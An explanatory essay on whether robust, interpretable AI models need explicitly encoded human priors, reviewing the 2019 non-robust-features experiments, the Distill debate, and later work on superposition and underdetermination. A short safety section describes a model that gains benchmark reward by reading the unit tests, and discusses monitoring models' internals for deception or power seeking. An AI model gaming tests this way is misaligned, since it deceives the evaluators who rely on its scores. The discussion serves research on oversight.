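# Must human priors be encoded explicitly to make AI models robust and interpretable, or is more data enough?

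## What is the disagreement about?

Most current AI systems learn from examples. To teach a model to recognise cats, for instance, engineers collect labelled photographs, and an algorithm adjusts the model until its answers match the labels. Researchers have long disagreed about how much human knowledge a model needs besides the examples. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) end *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* by concluding that getting both robustness and interpretability "will require explicitly encoding *human priors* into the training process". In their view, training for accuracy alone will not produce a model that withstands small, irrelevant changes to its inputs and whose workings people can follow. Someone must also build in a human preference about which patterns the model should use.

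The opposing view is that scale is enough, where scale means the amount of training data, the number of adjustable values in the model (its parameters) and the computation used in training. On this view, larger models with more varied data will come to use human-like concepts without special help. Its defenders often cite Rich Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, who argued in 2019 that general methods backed by computation beat hand-built knowledge. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus is a prominent critic of this view.

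### Two rules that fit the same examples

To train a classifier, engineers choose a loss, which is a score for how wrong its outputs are. An optimiser then changes the parameters θ in small steps to minimise the average loss ℓ(θ; x, y) over pairs of an input x and its correct label y. This objective doesn't specify how the classifier should arrive at y. A feature is any function of the input that a model can use, whether it tracks a dog's tail or some faint regularity in the pixels. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) concludes that if two features reduce the loss equally well, they are equally good choices as far as training goes.

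*The Next Decade in AI* (Marcus, 2020) gives a small example in which a network receives four binary numbers, 0010, 1000, 1010 and 0100, and must return each one unchanged. At least two rules fit these four cases.

| Input | Copy every digit | Copy three digits, then write 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0010 (in training) | 0010 | 0010 |
| 1010 (in training) | 1010 | 1010 |
| 0011 (new) | 0011 | 0010 |
| 1111 (new) | 1111 | 1110 |

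People immediately choose the first rule. A multilayer perceptron, one of the simplest neural networks, typically answers 1110 to the last input. All its training numbers were even, so the final digit was always 0, and the network learned to produce 0 there. Training it on all eight four-digit even numbers would not separate the rules, but a single odd number would contradict the second rule, so the variety of the data matters here much more than the quantity. This is an example of underdetermination, in which two or more hypotheses fit all the available data equally well.

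A prior makes a learner favour some hypotheses over others before the data distinguish between them. People approach this puzzle with a prior that treats every digit position alike. The perceptron favours the other rule because of its inductive bias, which is a learning system's preference among hypotheses that fit the data equally well. This bias comes from the system's architecture, objective or optimiser, and every network has one. *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) points out that when a network has more parameters than data, infinitely many settings fit the training set exactly but disagree everywhere else. Design choices, including the initial values and when training stops, determine which of these settings the network ends up with.

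These preferences are hard to pin down. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), an exchange about language models and linguistics, compares the preferences of large networks to soft leanings that evidence can outweigh, rather than to hard limits on what a network can learn. According to *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases* (2026), the field still lacks descriptors for comparing architectures precisely without running them, and matching an architecture to a dataset is largely trial and error.

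### Robust to what, interpretable to whom

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make a model err. For example, pixel changes too slight for a viewer to notice may cause a classifier to label a photo of a dog as "cat". Researchers measure a model's resistance by its robust accuracy, the share of inputs it still classifies correctly after a perturbation of limited size.

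Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it encounters in use, and it can occur without an adversary. *Are All Features Created Equal?*, a set of slides by Mądry, one of the 2019 paper's six authors, describes two medical examples. Networks that read X-rays detected where each image came from and adjusted their predictions accordingly, and a tumour classifier was more likely to answer "malignant" when the picture contained a ruler. Relying on either cue can improve accuracy on the original dataset but fail at another clinic. A defence against tiny pixel changes would not obviously fix this problem, so calling a model "robust" means little without specifying which changes it is robust to.

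"Interpretable" also covers two demands. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning. They imagine a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because the judge will act on it. Asking people to rate explanations measures only plausibility, because people who understood the model well enough to judge faithfulness would not need the explanation.

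A recent tool shows how easily an explanation can be plausible without being faithful to what the model computes. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a method for turning a language model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes between input and output, into English. One network writes a description of an activation, a second network rebuilds the activation from the description, and training rewards the first network when the rebuilt version is close to the original. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that success proves only that the text carries enough information to pick out the right activation, which a wrong description could also do. The reward doesn't require readable English either. The descriptions are readable because the first network starts out trained on summaries written by Claude,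 Anthropic's own model, and is penalised for drifting from their style. The developers therefore did add a prior in favour of human-readable text, but it made the descriptions plausible without ensuring that they were faithful, which has to be checked separately, as Anthropic recommends.

Ilyas and colleagues trace models' poor robustness and poor interpretability to the same cause. Standard models rely on features that predict the label well, but people cannot make sense of these features, and a tiny change to the input can reverse them. An explanation that includes them means nothing to a human reader, but leaving them out misrepresents how the model makes its predictions.

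### How a prior gets into training

*Informed Machine Learning* (2019), a survey of ways to combine data with existing knowledge, divides the usual pipeline into training data, the set of hypotheses a model can express, the learning algorithm and the final hypothesis. *Explainable Machine Learning with Prior Knowledge* (2021) describes how knowledge can enter at all four stages. At the last stage, people check or correct a finished model's output, which would not meet the 2019 survey's standard. Mądry thinks models will not be interpretable unless people intervene during training.

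The most visible way to encode a prior is through the model's architecture. In an equivariant network, the designers choose a symmetry, such as rotation, and fix in advance how the output must respond when the input rotates. A prior can also be encoded in the training objective. Adversarial training replaces the ordinary loss with the maximum of ℓ(θ; x + δ, y) over all permitted changes δ to the input x, and a person decides which changes to permit. Fel and colleagues add a penalty to the task loss R, so that training minimises R + λω, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The term ω can measure how strongly the answer depends on a concept the developers have ruled out, such as an applicant's gender when a model screens résumés.

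People also choose what data to collect and how to label it. Finally, people give feedback by comparing a model's outputs, and further training makes the kind they prefer more likely. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, count such feedback among the ways of specifying human concepts to machines.

Labels show that the meaning of "explicitly" is unclear. People who sort photographs into "dog" and "cat" impose human categories, so the standard classifiers of 2019 contained a human prior before anyone tried to add one. That prior was partial, because labels specify which pictures belong together but not which features a model should use to recognise them. Rocha and colleagues suggest that the real division is over whether a prior is declared. People can read, dispute and replace a written vocabulary of basic concepts, whereas an image network's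 prior is spread across its design choices, so there is no single object to examine.

How strong the 2019 claim is therefore depends on what counts as an explicit human prior. The claim is close to trivial if every label and human-written web page counts, since hardly any model lacks them, and very bold if only hand-written rules count. A workable middle reading is that an explicit human prior is a preference from human perception, concepts or judgement that somebody deliberately puts into the architecture, objective or training data. Ilyas and colleagues seem to mean something like this, in a fairly simple form, since their own example is adversarial training, which they describe as enforcing a prior over features. In adversarial training, people decide which inputs count as nearly the same.

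### Four claims that travel together

Arguments about human priors tend to run four claims together, and only one of them is settled.

It is settled that learning of any kind needs some prior. Suppose a learner must label n unseen cases as 0 or 1. There are 2ⁿ possible answer keys, and exactly half of them match the learner's guess for any given case. Averaged over all the keys, every learner therefore scores 50 per cent. This is one of the "no free lunch" theorems of the 1990s, and both camps can accept it. To beat chance, a learner has to favour some answer keys over others, and the examples it has seen cannot by themselves justify that preference.

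Whether human-like concepts require human priors is in dispute. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue that real data are nothing like a random draw from all answer keys. They are highly compressible, so a general preference for simple patterns (those that a short program can generate) helps a lot in many fields. That preference is not specifically human. The researchers reshaped tables of advertising clicks and airline delays into images, fed them to networks designed for photographs, and could still prove bounds on the networks' error on new cases. But their argument concerns accuracy on new cases of the same sort, and they treat adversarial and out-of-distribution failures as a separate matter. Simplicity is also a limited guide. In Marcus's puzzle, "copy every digit" looks like the simpler rule, yet the perceptron misses it. Hewitt and colleagues start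 from the premise that human and machine concepts differ. They cite the 37th move in the second game of AlphaGo's 2016 match against Lee Sedol, which surprised experts and may have come from a pattern that no human player had thought of.

A third claim is that people must encode human priors deliberately. Rocha and colleagues come close to making this claim. In the successful cases they review, where a network stays exact beyond its training data, a person had supplied the relevant structure beforehand, and enlarging the network leaves the exact part unchanged. But exactness is a stricter standard than ordinary robustness. Human priors could also be necessary without anyone having to encode them deliberately, because text written by people is full of human categories that nobody put there for a model. The 2019 sentence depends on both this claim and the previous one, and the no-free-lunch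 theorem supports neither.

The last claim is that scale supplies human-like concepts in practice. Hewitt and colleagues call this "automatic convergence" and reject it. As they present it, the argument is that the overlap between what people and models understand has grown quickly, so the remaining gap will close. They reply that superhuman systems will probably widen the gap again. Both predictions are extrapolations, and choosing between them requires measurements. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) contrasts Sutton's view with that of Anirudh Goyal and Yoshua Bengio, who hold that reliable generalisation beyond the training data requires inductive biases that generic scale does not supply. Those biases need not be human ones, so even if Goyal and Bengio are right, part of the 2019 claim remains open.

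Different kinds of scale can also have opposing effects. *Latent Taxonomies* (2026) reports an experiment that added new facts to language models during further training and measured how far the models extended those facts to related categories. Larger models extended the facts less when the amount of data was held fixed. The hypothesised explanation is that larger models memorise the individual facts faster.

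### Why safety researchers care

Fel and colleagues describe two models that earn the same reward on a benchmark, one by solving the task and the other by reading the unit tests that check the answer. An evaluator can't tell them apart by their scores. Inspecting their internals might reveal the difference, but only if the evaluator can match something there to the human concept of cheating. Any attempt to oversee an AI system by inspecting its internals similarly depends on matching them to human concepts.

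In *Xeno-Interpretability*, Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) note that monitoring relies on categories humans can specify, such as deception or power seeking. A model might also use distinctions for which people have no adequate concept. Researchers could locate such a distinction, switch it on and off and record the effects, and still be unable to say what it stands for. Pierucci and colleagues accept that it is an empirical question whether trained models contain any such distinctions.

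The stakes look larger to people who expect AI to become far more capable than humans. *What is the natural abstractions hypothesis?*, an introductory text, explains that if such systems reliably use roughly human concepts, no fundamental barrier prevents people from interpreting them. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth considers what happens if human concepts do not translate into the AI's own. Interpretability would then yield at best weak correlations that fail in new situations. Wentworth attributes this view to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing pessimist about AI, and gives it about a 10 to 20 per cent chance of being right. Yudkowsky replied that human and AI concepts might overlap a good deal where they serve to predict the natural world, but he expected much less overlap on concepts that depend on the mind using them, such as "easy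 to understand". He includes human values among these mind-dependent concepts, along with corrigibility, an AI's readiness to accept correction. If he is right, people inspecting a model would find its concept of an electron more easily than its concept of following instructions.

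## What did the 2019 experiments show about the features models use?

Ilyas and colleagues drew their conclusion about human priors from 2019 experiments on image classifiers. They traced the success of adversarial perturbations to real patterns that people cannot see in photographs. Earlier researchers had mostly treated that success as an accident, due to quirks of the training sample or to the large number of dimensions in an image.

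### Useful, robust and non-robust features

The paper's definitions cover the simplest case, in which the label y is +1 or −1. A feature f converts an input x into a number. The researchers rescale each feature to have mean 0 and variance 1, so that it can't look useful just because its values are large. Below, E is the average over the data distribution, and Δ(x) is the set of changes an adversary may make to x.

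- A feature is ρ-useful if E[y·f(x)] ≥ ρ for some ρ > 0. It tends to be positive when the label is +1 and negative when the label is −1.
- A feature is γ-robustly useful if E[min y·f(x + δ)] ≥ γ for some γ > 0, where the minimum runs over every δ in Δ(x). It still predicts the label after the worst permitted change.
- A useful, non-robust feature is ρ-useful for some ρ clearly above zero, but is not γ-robustly useful for any γ ≥ 0.

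People choose Δ(x), and an ordinary training loss does not use it. In these experiments, Δ(x) contains every change whose Euclidean length (the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values) is at most ε. The main dataset, CIFAR-10, contains 32 by 32 pixel colour photographs in ten classes. At ε = 0.5, a change spread evenly over such a photograph alters each colour value by less than 1 per cent of its range.

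### An example with two features

Suppose a classifier has only two features, which vary independently within each class and follow bell curves. Feature A differs a lot between the classes but is noisy, while feature B differs very little but is extremely consistent.

| | Feature A | Feature B |
|---|---|---|
| Class means | +1 and −1 | +0.1 and −0.1 |
| Standard deviation within a class | 1 | 0.02 |
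| Usefulness, E[y·f(x)], after rescaling | 0.71 | 0.98 |
| The same after the worst shift of up to 0.2 | 0.57 | −0.98 |

For data like these, the most accurate rule weights each feature by its class mean divided by its variance, so the weight is 1/1² = 1 for A and 0.1/0.02² = 250 for B. The classifier computes A + 250B and predicts the class from the sign of the result. For the positive class, this score averages 1 + 25 = 26 with a standard deviation of about 5.1, so the classifier errs about twice in ten million cases.

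If an adversary lowers both features by 0.2, the average score drops by 50.2 (0.2 from A and 50 from the other feature) to −24.2, and the classifier is right in only about one case in a million. A classifier that used A alone would be right about 84 per cent of the time on ordinary inputs and 79 per cent under the same attack.

More samples from this distribution would not help. They would make the estimated means and variances more precise and bring the weights closer to 1 and 250. Training against shifts of 0.2 would fix the problem by cutting B's weight to zero, but the classifier would lose those extra percentage points of ordinary accuracy. Someone also has to choose the figure of 0.2. If the adversary could shift each feature by only 0.05, B would count as robust, and a classifier using B alone would still be right 99 per cent of the time under attack.

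### A training set without the non-robust features

Nobody can list the features of a real photograph, so Ilyas and colleagues used trained networks instead. They first trained a classifier adversarially at ε = 0.5 and treated the activations in its last layer before the output as a set of robust features. For each training photograph x, they picked another photograph at random and adjusted its pixels in 1,000 small steps until the classifier's activations for it nearly matched those for x. They gave the resulting image the label of x. Whatever remains of the random starting photograph is unrelated to that label, so in principle only the classifier's robust features can help predict it.

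The researchers trained a new classifier on these "robustified" images in the ordinary way and tested it on unmodified CIFAR-10 photographs.

| Training images and method | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.25 | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original images, ordinary training | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Original images, adversarial training | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Robustified images, ordinary training | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
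| Images rebuilt from a standard network's features, ordinary training | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

The last row is a control for the rebuilding procedure. The same procedure produced a classifier with almost no robustness when it used a standard network's features instead of the robust ones. Both results held when the new classifier had a different architecture from the old one, which makes it unlikely that the images simply encoded the old network's weights.

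So whether ordinary training produces a fragile classifier depends partly on the dataset. The new classifier still received a human prior through its training data, because an adversarially trained network had filtered every image, and people had chosen the perturbations that network learned to withstand. The result therefore doesn't show that the right data are enough without a human prior. The new classifier was also much less robust, with 21.9 per cent robust accuracy at ε = 0.5, compared with 70.9 per cent for adversarial training.

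### Learning from labels that look wrong

A separate experiment tested whether non-robust features are enough on their own. For each photograph, the researchers picked a target class, perturbed the photograph slightly until a standard classifier assigned it that class, and labelled it with the target class. To a person, the result looks mislabelled, such as a photograph of a dog labelled "frog".

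The experiments used two training sets built this way. In the random-target set, the target is a random class, so a picture's visible content should not help predict its label. In the fixed-target set, the target is always the next class on the list. Every picture of a dog is labeled "frog", so a network that learned from visible content would call real dogs frogs.

The researchers then trained new classifiers on each set and tested them on ordinary photographs with correct labels. Restricted ImageNet, the other dataset, has larger photographs in nine broad classes such as dog, bird and insect.

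| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10 per cent on CIFAR-10. The fixed-target result is more striking because a network that relied on what people see in the training pictures would have scored close to zero. To reach 43.7 per cent, the network must have learned some faint pattern of "frog" from perturbed pictures of dogs and then recognised it in pictures of real frogs.

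Ilyas and colleagues checked this by scoring the same network against labels shifted by one class, the answers it would give if it relied on visible content. It matched 16.2 per cent of them. When they used an adversarially trained classifier to make the perturbations, the new network scored 5.8 per cent on the true labels and 65.5 per cent on the shifted ones. Small changes aimed at robust features carry little information about the target class, so the network learned from the visible content. The networks trained on images perturbed using a standard classifier also did reasonably well on CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set, scoring 55 per cent for random targets and 44 per cent for fixed ones.

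The experiment also helps explain why a perturbation designed for one network often fools another. The researchers trained five architectures on the fixed-target set made with a ResNet-50, a widely used image network. The better an architecture learned from that set, the more often perturbations made for the ResNet-50 fooled ordinary classifiers of that architecture. This fits the explanation that networks are vulnerable to the same attacks because they have learned the same non-robust features.

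### From the results to "human priors"

The argument from these experiments to the sentence about human priors has several premises, and the evidence for them is uneven.

The fixed-target result is good evidence that standard datasets contain useful, non-robust features, though it covers only two image datasets, one with ten classes and one with nine.

The next premise is that standard training makes models rely on such features, because the loss treats all useful features alike. The paper illustrates this with a small dataset that many classifiers separate perfectly. One of these classifiers is also perfectly robust, but training with any standard loss produces a fragile one. Still, the loss alone does not determine which features a network learns. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, concede that perhaps only certain architectures can learn the features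 that make models fragile. An inductive bias that isn't particularly human might therefore keep a network from learning them, even though the standard networks in these experiments did learn them.

The researchers infer from this that models will remain vulnerable unless training explicitly discourages them from using non-robust features. That holds if the added data is of the same kind, as the two-feature example shows. The researchers also accept that robust learning needs more examples, because a model that ignores some features gets less information from each image. But they did not vary the size or variety of the original training data, so their results don't show what would happen if new photographs broke the link between a non-robust feature and the label.

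Human judgment enters the argument through Δ(x). Nothing in the data requires two images to count as the same because they look the same to a person, so people have to supply that standard. This premise needs no experiment, because it is conceptual, and it is hard to dispute if robustness means being insensitive to changes that people would ignore. But it shows only that people must set the target, and a model might reach that target without anyone building it into training.

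The experiments give the least direct support to the claim about interpretability, because they did not test whether anyone could understand a model. The claim also depends on non-robust features being incomprehensible to people. Even if they are, removing them might be necessary but not enough to make a model interpretable.

The results are strong evidence that training a model to maximise accuracy on a fixed dataset does not reliably lead it to use the same features as people. The claim that robust and interpretable models "will require explicitly encoding human priors" is much stronger, because it rules out every other method, including ones nobody had tried in 2019.

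### The exchange in Distill

In August 2019 the online journal *Distill* published several comments on the paper with the researchers' replies. Engstrom and colleagues framed the dispute as a choice between two worlds. In World 1, a model is highly sensitive to signals that are useless for classifying real images. Perturbations exploit this bug, and better training should eventually remove it. In World 2, perturbations change features that do help classify new images, so there may be no bug to fix. The fixed-target result could not occur in World 1, because a network trained on useless signals would fail on ordinary photographs.

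Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that some adversarial examples exploit useful features of the data, while others exploit flaws in a particular network. Nakkiran searched for perturbations that would fool one network while ten others, trained from different starting values, still gave the right answer. These perturbations fooled the intended network 98.6 per cent of the time but a freshly trained one only 0.8 per cent of the time. An ordinary attack fooled the freshly trained network 52.1 per cent of the time. A new network trained on images with Nakkiran's perturbations also learned nothing useful from them. In a repeat of the fixed-target experiment, it scored 2.5 per cent on the true labels and 75.9 per cent on the shifted ones.

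A toy problem illustrated the same point. The task was to tell all-black images from all-white ones, with slight pixel noise and one label in ten wrong. A simple robust solution exists, but a network trained to 99.9 per cent accuracy on 10,000 such images became so fragile that a tiny perturbation reversed nearly all its answers. The network must have memorised wrong labels, since no classifier could otherwise exceed 90 per cent training accuracy. Stopping after one pass through the data gave a robust classifier without any human prior about images. Such bugs should become rarer as datasets grow and networks become less prone to memorising mistakes, but useful non-robust features would remain.

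Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had never meant that all adversarial examples come from useful features. Their thesis was that vulnerability will not disappear as researchers fix bugs, which holds if some examples come from such features. They added that networks did not learn from perturbations that failed to transfer, which strengthens the link between transfer and useful features. This is a good answer to the main objection. They are on less secure ground in claiming that networks trained on the fixed-target set rely more on hidden patterns than on visible content. When Nakkiran repeated the experiment with ordinary attacks, networks relied slightly more on hidden patterns if the limit applied to the Euclidean length of the change (33.2 per cent against 27.3), but more on visible content if it applied to the largest change in any one pixel value (40.4 per cent against 23.7).

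Nakkiran also warned that an attacker who imperceptibly altered every training image, but left the labels correct, could make the trained classifier answer with a neighbouring class 43.7 per cent of the time.

Nakkiran also criticized the formal definition as vacuous, arguing that every data distribution has non-robust features under it. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, described one way to construct them, by adding a useless, fragile signal to a useful, robust one. The sum still predicts the label, but an adversary can reverse it by attacking the useless part. Engstrom and colleagues agreed that their definition allows such features, but replied that these could not explain their experimental result. In the fixed-target set, a perturbation would flip only the useless part, while the robust part would teach the network the wrong class, so the network would fail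 on ordinary photographs. The experiment therefore supports a stronger claim than the formulas express, but the field still lacked a precise account of what a non-robust feature is.

Another concern was that the perturbations might contain faint traces of visible features. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) tested this by training a linear classifier using only ten provably robust features. It scored 23.5 per cent after training on the random-target set, so robust features account for at least part of the 63.3 per cent that the full network reached on CIFAR-10. After training on the fixed-target set, it scored 6.81 per cent, which is worse than guessing. Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had designed the fixed-target set with this problem in mind. The random-target figures therefore overstate what non-robust features can do, and the fixed-target figures are more reliable.

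Eric Wallace, in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, interpreted the experiments differently. The labels look wrong to a person but match the original classifier's outputs, so training on them may simply copy that classifier into a new one, which researchers call distillation. Wallace obtained the effect without perturbations by training a new network only on handwritten digits that an earlier network had misclassified, labelled with its wrong outputs. The new network still learned to classify many digits correctly.

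The reply was that distillation and non-robust features are compatible explanations. The new networks had different architectures, so they could not have copied the original's weights and must have learned the same features. If those features had been useless, the new networks would have been useless too. Nakkiran's non-transferring perturbations support this reply. The labels there also matched the original classifier's answers, but the new network learned nothing about the true classes. The reply also compares ordinary training to distilling features from the people who labelled the data. The mislabelled sets show that this transfer can be incomplete, since a network can match people's labels while using features that no labeller noticed.

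### Do non-robust features mean anything?

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) asked whether something should count as a feature if it helps with only one kind of training. They rebuilt images from the features of robust and standard classifiers, much as the 2019 experiments had, and trained networks on these images by four methods. One method used labels. The other three were self-supervised, meaning that the network learned without labels, either by matching altered copies of the same image, by filling in hidden patches or by removing noise. The researchers then used a simple linear classifier on top of each network to measure how much it had learned about the classes.

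Li and colleagues divided each method's score by its score on the original images and took the lowest ratio across the four methods. On CIFAR-10, this ratio was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. On Tiny ImageNet, a dataset with 200 classes, non-robust features retained 0.645 of the original performance when training used labels, but only 0.074 when it relied on matching altered copies of images. Perturbations transferred well between architectures trained with labels, but poorly between training methods. They concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to a training method.

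The 2019 finding was about predicting labels, so this doesn't refute it. It does show that the training objective strongly affects which non-robust features a network learns. That bears on whether human priors must be encoded explicitly, because an objective such as filling in missing patches contains no explicit human judgement about which images look alike. However, networks trained by these methods were not robust either, so changing the objective seems to have replaced one set of weaknesses with another.

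Non-robust features may also be less foreign to human perception than the 2019 paper suggested. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon, 2021) proposed that many of them respond to small parts of meaningful patterns, such as the texture of a dog's nose, rather than to unrelated quirks of the dataset. To check this, the researchers trained classifiers on the two kinds of mislabelled set and tested them on images rebuilt to contain only robust features. If robust and non-robust features were unrelated, a classifier trained on non-robust features would do no better than chance on these images.

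The random-target classifier scored 21 to 23 per cent on the CIFAR-10 images rebuilt from robust networks, where chance is 10 per cent. The stricter fixed-target classifier scored only 11 to 14 per cent. On a nine-class version of ImageNet, where chance is about 11 per cent, it scored 22 to 24 per cent. These results show some overlap, though it is modest, at least on CIFAR-10. Where there is overlap, a person might come to understand a non-robust feature as part of something familiar, which weakens the assumption that such features are always incomprehensible.

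### Superposition as a cause of vulnerability

Another explanation for adversarial vulnerability is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by representing them as overlapping directions. Gorton and Lewis (2025) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that this overlap may be a major cause of the vulnerability, or even the main one.

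Suppose features i and j correspond to directions fᵢ and fⱼ in the network's activations. If the directions are not perpendicular, activating feature i with strength aᵢ also makes feature j look active by aᵢ⟨fᵢ, fⱼ⟩, where ⟨fᵢ, fⱼ⟩ measures their overlap. Normally only a few features are active at once, and the network can learn to suppress the small errors that result. But an attacker can nudge many features together so that the errors add up. If 100 features each overlap with a target feature by 0.1, raising each of them by 0.05 adds 0.005 per feature to the target's apparent activation, for a total of 0.5. The attacker can repeat this at every layer.

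Gorton and Lewis tested the idea in small networks that compressed 100 features into 20 units and then reconstructed them. When fewer features were active at a time, the networks packed in more of them and generally became easier to attack. Adversarial training reversed this, and interference was about twice as high in standard networks as in robust ones. They then studied ResNet-18 image classifiers with sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to break activations into many features, with only a few active at once. The autoencoders reconstructed the activations of more robust classifiers with less error, a sign of less superposition. In the last stage of a classifier, a strong attack raised the average number of active features from 126 to 351.

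In small networks, there is causal evidence that superposition affects robustness and that robustness affects superposition. The evidence for real classifiers is weaker because nobody can yet change superposition directly and measure the effect on robustness. The 2019 account would also explain the autoencoder result, since a network that stops using non-robust features has fewer features to store. For the mislabelled images, Gorton and Lewis suggest that perturbations carry interfering mixtures of features that are useful in their own right, but they did not test this.

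If they are right, part of the problem comes from the network's limited capacity rather than from patterns hidden in the photographs. Superposition lets a network behave like a much larger one, so making it robust would mean losing some of that extra capacity. Robustness and interpretability would still go together, as Ilyas and colleagues claimed, but the reason would be that features stored separately are both harder to attack and easier to read.

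*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) offers another explanation, based on geometry. It argues that the images a network accepts as cats take up so much of the space of possible images that any picture of a dog or an aeroplane lies very close to one of them. On this view, the network's concept of a cat is far too broad, whichever features it uses. This explanation would still have to account for why training on mislabelled images works.

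### How many attacks use non-robust features?

In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) measured how often adversarial samples exploit bugs and how often they exploit useful features. They repeated the mislabelled-image experiment on CIFAR-10 and got similar results, with 62.0 per cent for random targets and 33.4 per cent for fixed ones. They then attacked one network and showed the perturbed images to four others, trained in the same way from different starting values. If the other four networks' outputs barely changed, the perturbation had exploited a blind spot of the first network. The researchers call these cases adversarial bugs.

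Stronger attacks produced a smaller share of bugs. A perturbation counts here as a bug if it moved the other networks less than a tenth of the way between the two classes. Bugs made up 64.3 per cent of successful perturbations when the attack could change each colour value in an image by one brightness step out of 255. The share fell to 39.6 per cent at three steps, 14.5 per cent at five and 0.2 per cent at eight. Bugs were also easy to disrupt. About 86 per cent of the images made with Nakkiran's method went back to their correct label after small random rotations, crops and colour changes, whereas 95 per cent of ordinary adversarial images kept the wrong one.

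The same study helps to explain why robustified images give only partial protection. Li and colleagues had used a stronger attack, limited to four steps per colour value, on networks trained on such images. Robust accuracy was 12.4 per cent in one test and 0.2 per cent in another, where the network had learned without labels. They concluded that robust features alone were not enough. In Crawford and colleagues' version, accuracy at eight steps was 2.0 per cent, against 61.6 per cent for an adversarially trained network. Most of the successful attacks at that strength exploited useful features, not bugs, so non-robust features had evidently come back. Their explanation is that robust features can themselves be made up of non-robust ones, and that filtering the data does not stop a network trained in the ordinary way from learning the parts instead of the whole.

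Crawford and colleagues also compared two ways of making networks more robust. Sharpness-aware minimisation trains a network to keep its loss low when its parameters change slightly, and involves no human judgement about images. This method cut the share of bugs among one-step attacks from 64.3 to 27.8 per cent. But the average perturbation needed to change the features themselves had a Euclidean length of 0.38, the same as after ordinary training. Adversarial training, in which people choose the perturbations, raised it to 1.61.

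## Can more data decide which concept a model learns?

The 2019 experiments left open whether a bigger or broader collection of photographs would have led the networks to learn more human-like features. Defenders of scale expect that it would. But according to the five-step absent-concept argument, no amount of the available data is enough for some human concepts.

1. A learner's training data, objective and inductive bias together settle which hypothesis it adopts.
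2. For some human concepts, a rival that people don't use fits the available data equally well, or almost equally well.
3. More data of the same kind will not favour the human concept over such a rival, so the inductive bias decides between them.
4. Ordinary training gives no assurance that this bias will agree with people's.
5. For these concepts, people must therefore supply the missing preference deliberately, as an explicit human prior.

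Step 1 is close to a definition. Step 2 is an empirical claim that could hold for many concepts or very few. The strength of the rest of the argument depends on why the data don't distinguish the human concept from its rival. The data may contain no cases that separate the two, such cases may be very rare, or the human concept may depend on facts about people that nobody recorded.

### Nothing in the data separates the concepts

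*Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')*, a research proposal by Beth Barnes, describes a set of dog photographs in which every husky stands on snow. "A husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf" and "a husky is a lot of white pixels in the bottom half of the picture" fit this set equally well. A person finds the white-pixel rule absurd, but a network's architecture probably doesn't make the network less likely to learn it, so the network may fail to recognise a husky on grass.

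Bayes' rule shows why more photographs of this kind don't help. Take a classifier for cows and two hypotheses, that the label "cow" goes with a cow's shape and that it goes with grass. After some data, the odds between them are

P(shape | data) / P(grass | data) = [P(shape) / P(grass)] × [P(data | shape) / P(data | grass)].

The last factor is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much better one hypothesis predicts the data than the other. Suppose every cow in the collection stands on grass and every picture of grass contains a cow. Both hypotheses then predict the same label for every picture. Each picture multiplies the odds by 1, so even a billion pictures would leave the odds unchanged.

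If 5 per cent of all labels are wrong, adding a single photograph of a cow on sand, labelled "cow", multiplies the odds in favour of shape over grass by 0.95/0.05 = 19. The probability of this label is 0.95 if labels depend on shape. If they depend on grass, the label must be a mistake, which has a probability of 0.05.

| Training pictures | Odds, shape to grass | Probability of shape |
|---|---|---|
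| None | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| A billion cows on grass | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| The same, plus one cow on sand | 19 to 4 | 83% |
| The same, plus two cows on sand | 361 to 4 | 99% |

The kind of data matters here, not the quantity. An empty meadow labelled "no cow" would have the same effect as the cow on sand. Even a learner that started with odds of a million to one against shape would favour shape after five such pictures.

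It also matters how the image of a cow on sand got into the dataset. If someone added it because they knew that grass is irrelevant to identifying cows, they put a human prior into the training data. But a large enough web scrape might include such an image without anyone choosing it.

### The separating cases are rare

Suppose instead that one cow picture in 100,000 shows the cow off the grass. More data now helps, because half a million cow pictures will contain about five exceptions, enough to overturn odds of a million to one. Step 3 is therefore false for an ideal Bayesian learner choosing between just these two rules.

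A large real network can instead keep the grass rule and memorise the exceptions, which also fits the training set perfectly. Classifying the exceptions correctly adds only a thousandth of a percentage point to its accuracy on cow pictures, so training does little to favour the better rule. As *You Are What You Eat* (2025) points out, Bayesian theory even predicts that a learner will sometimes prefer a simpler, less accurate model to a more complex, accurate one.

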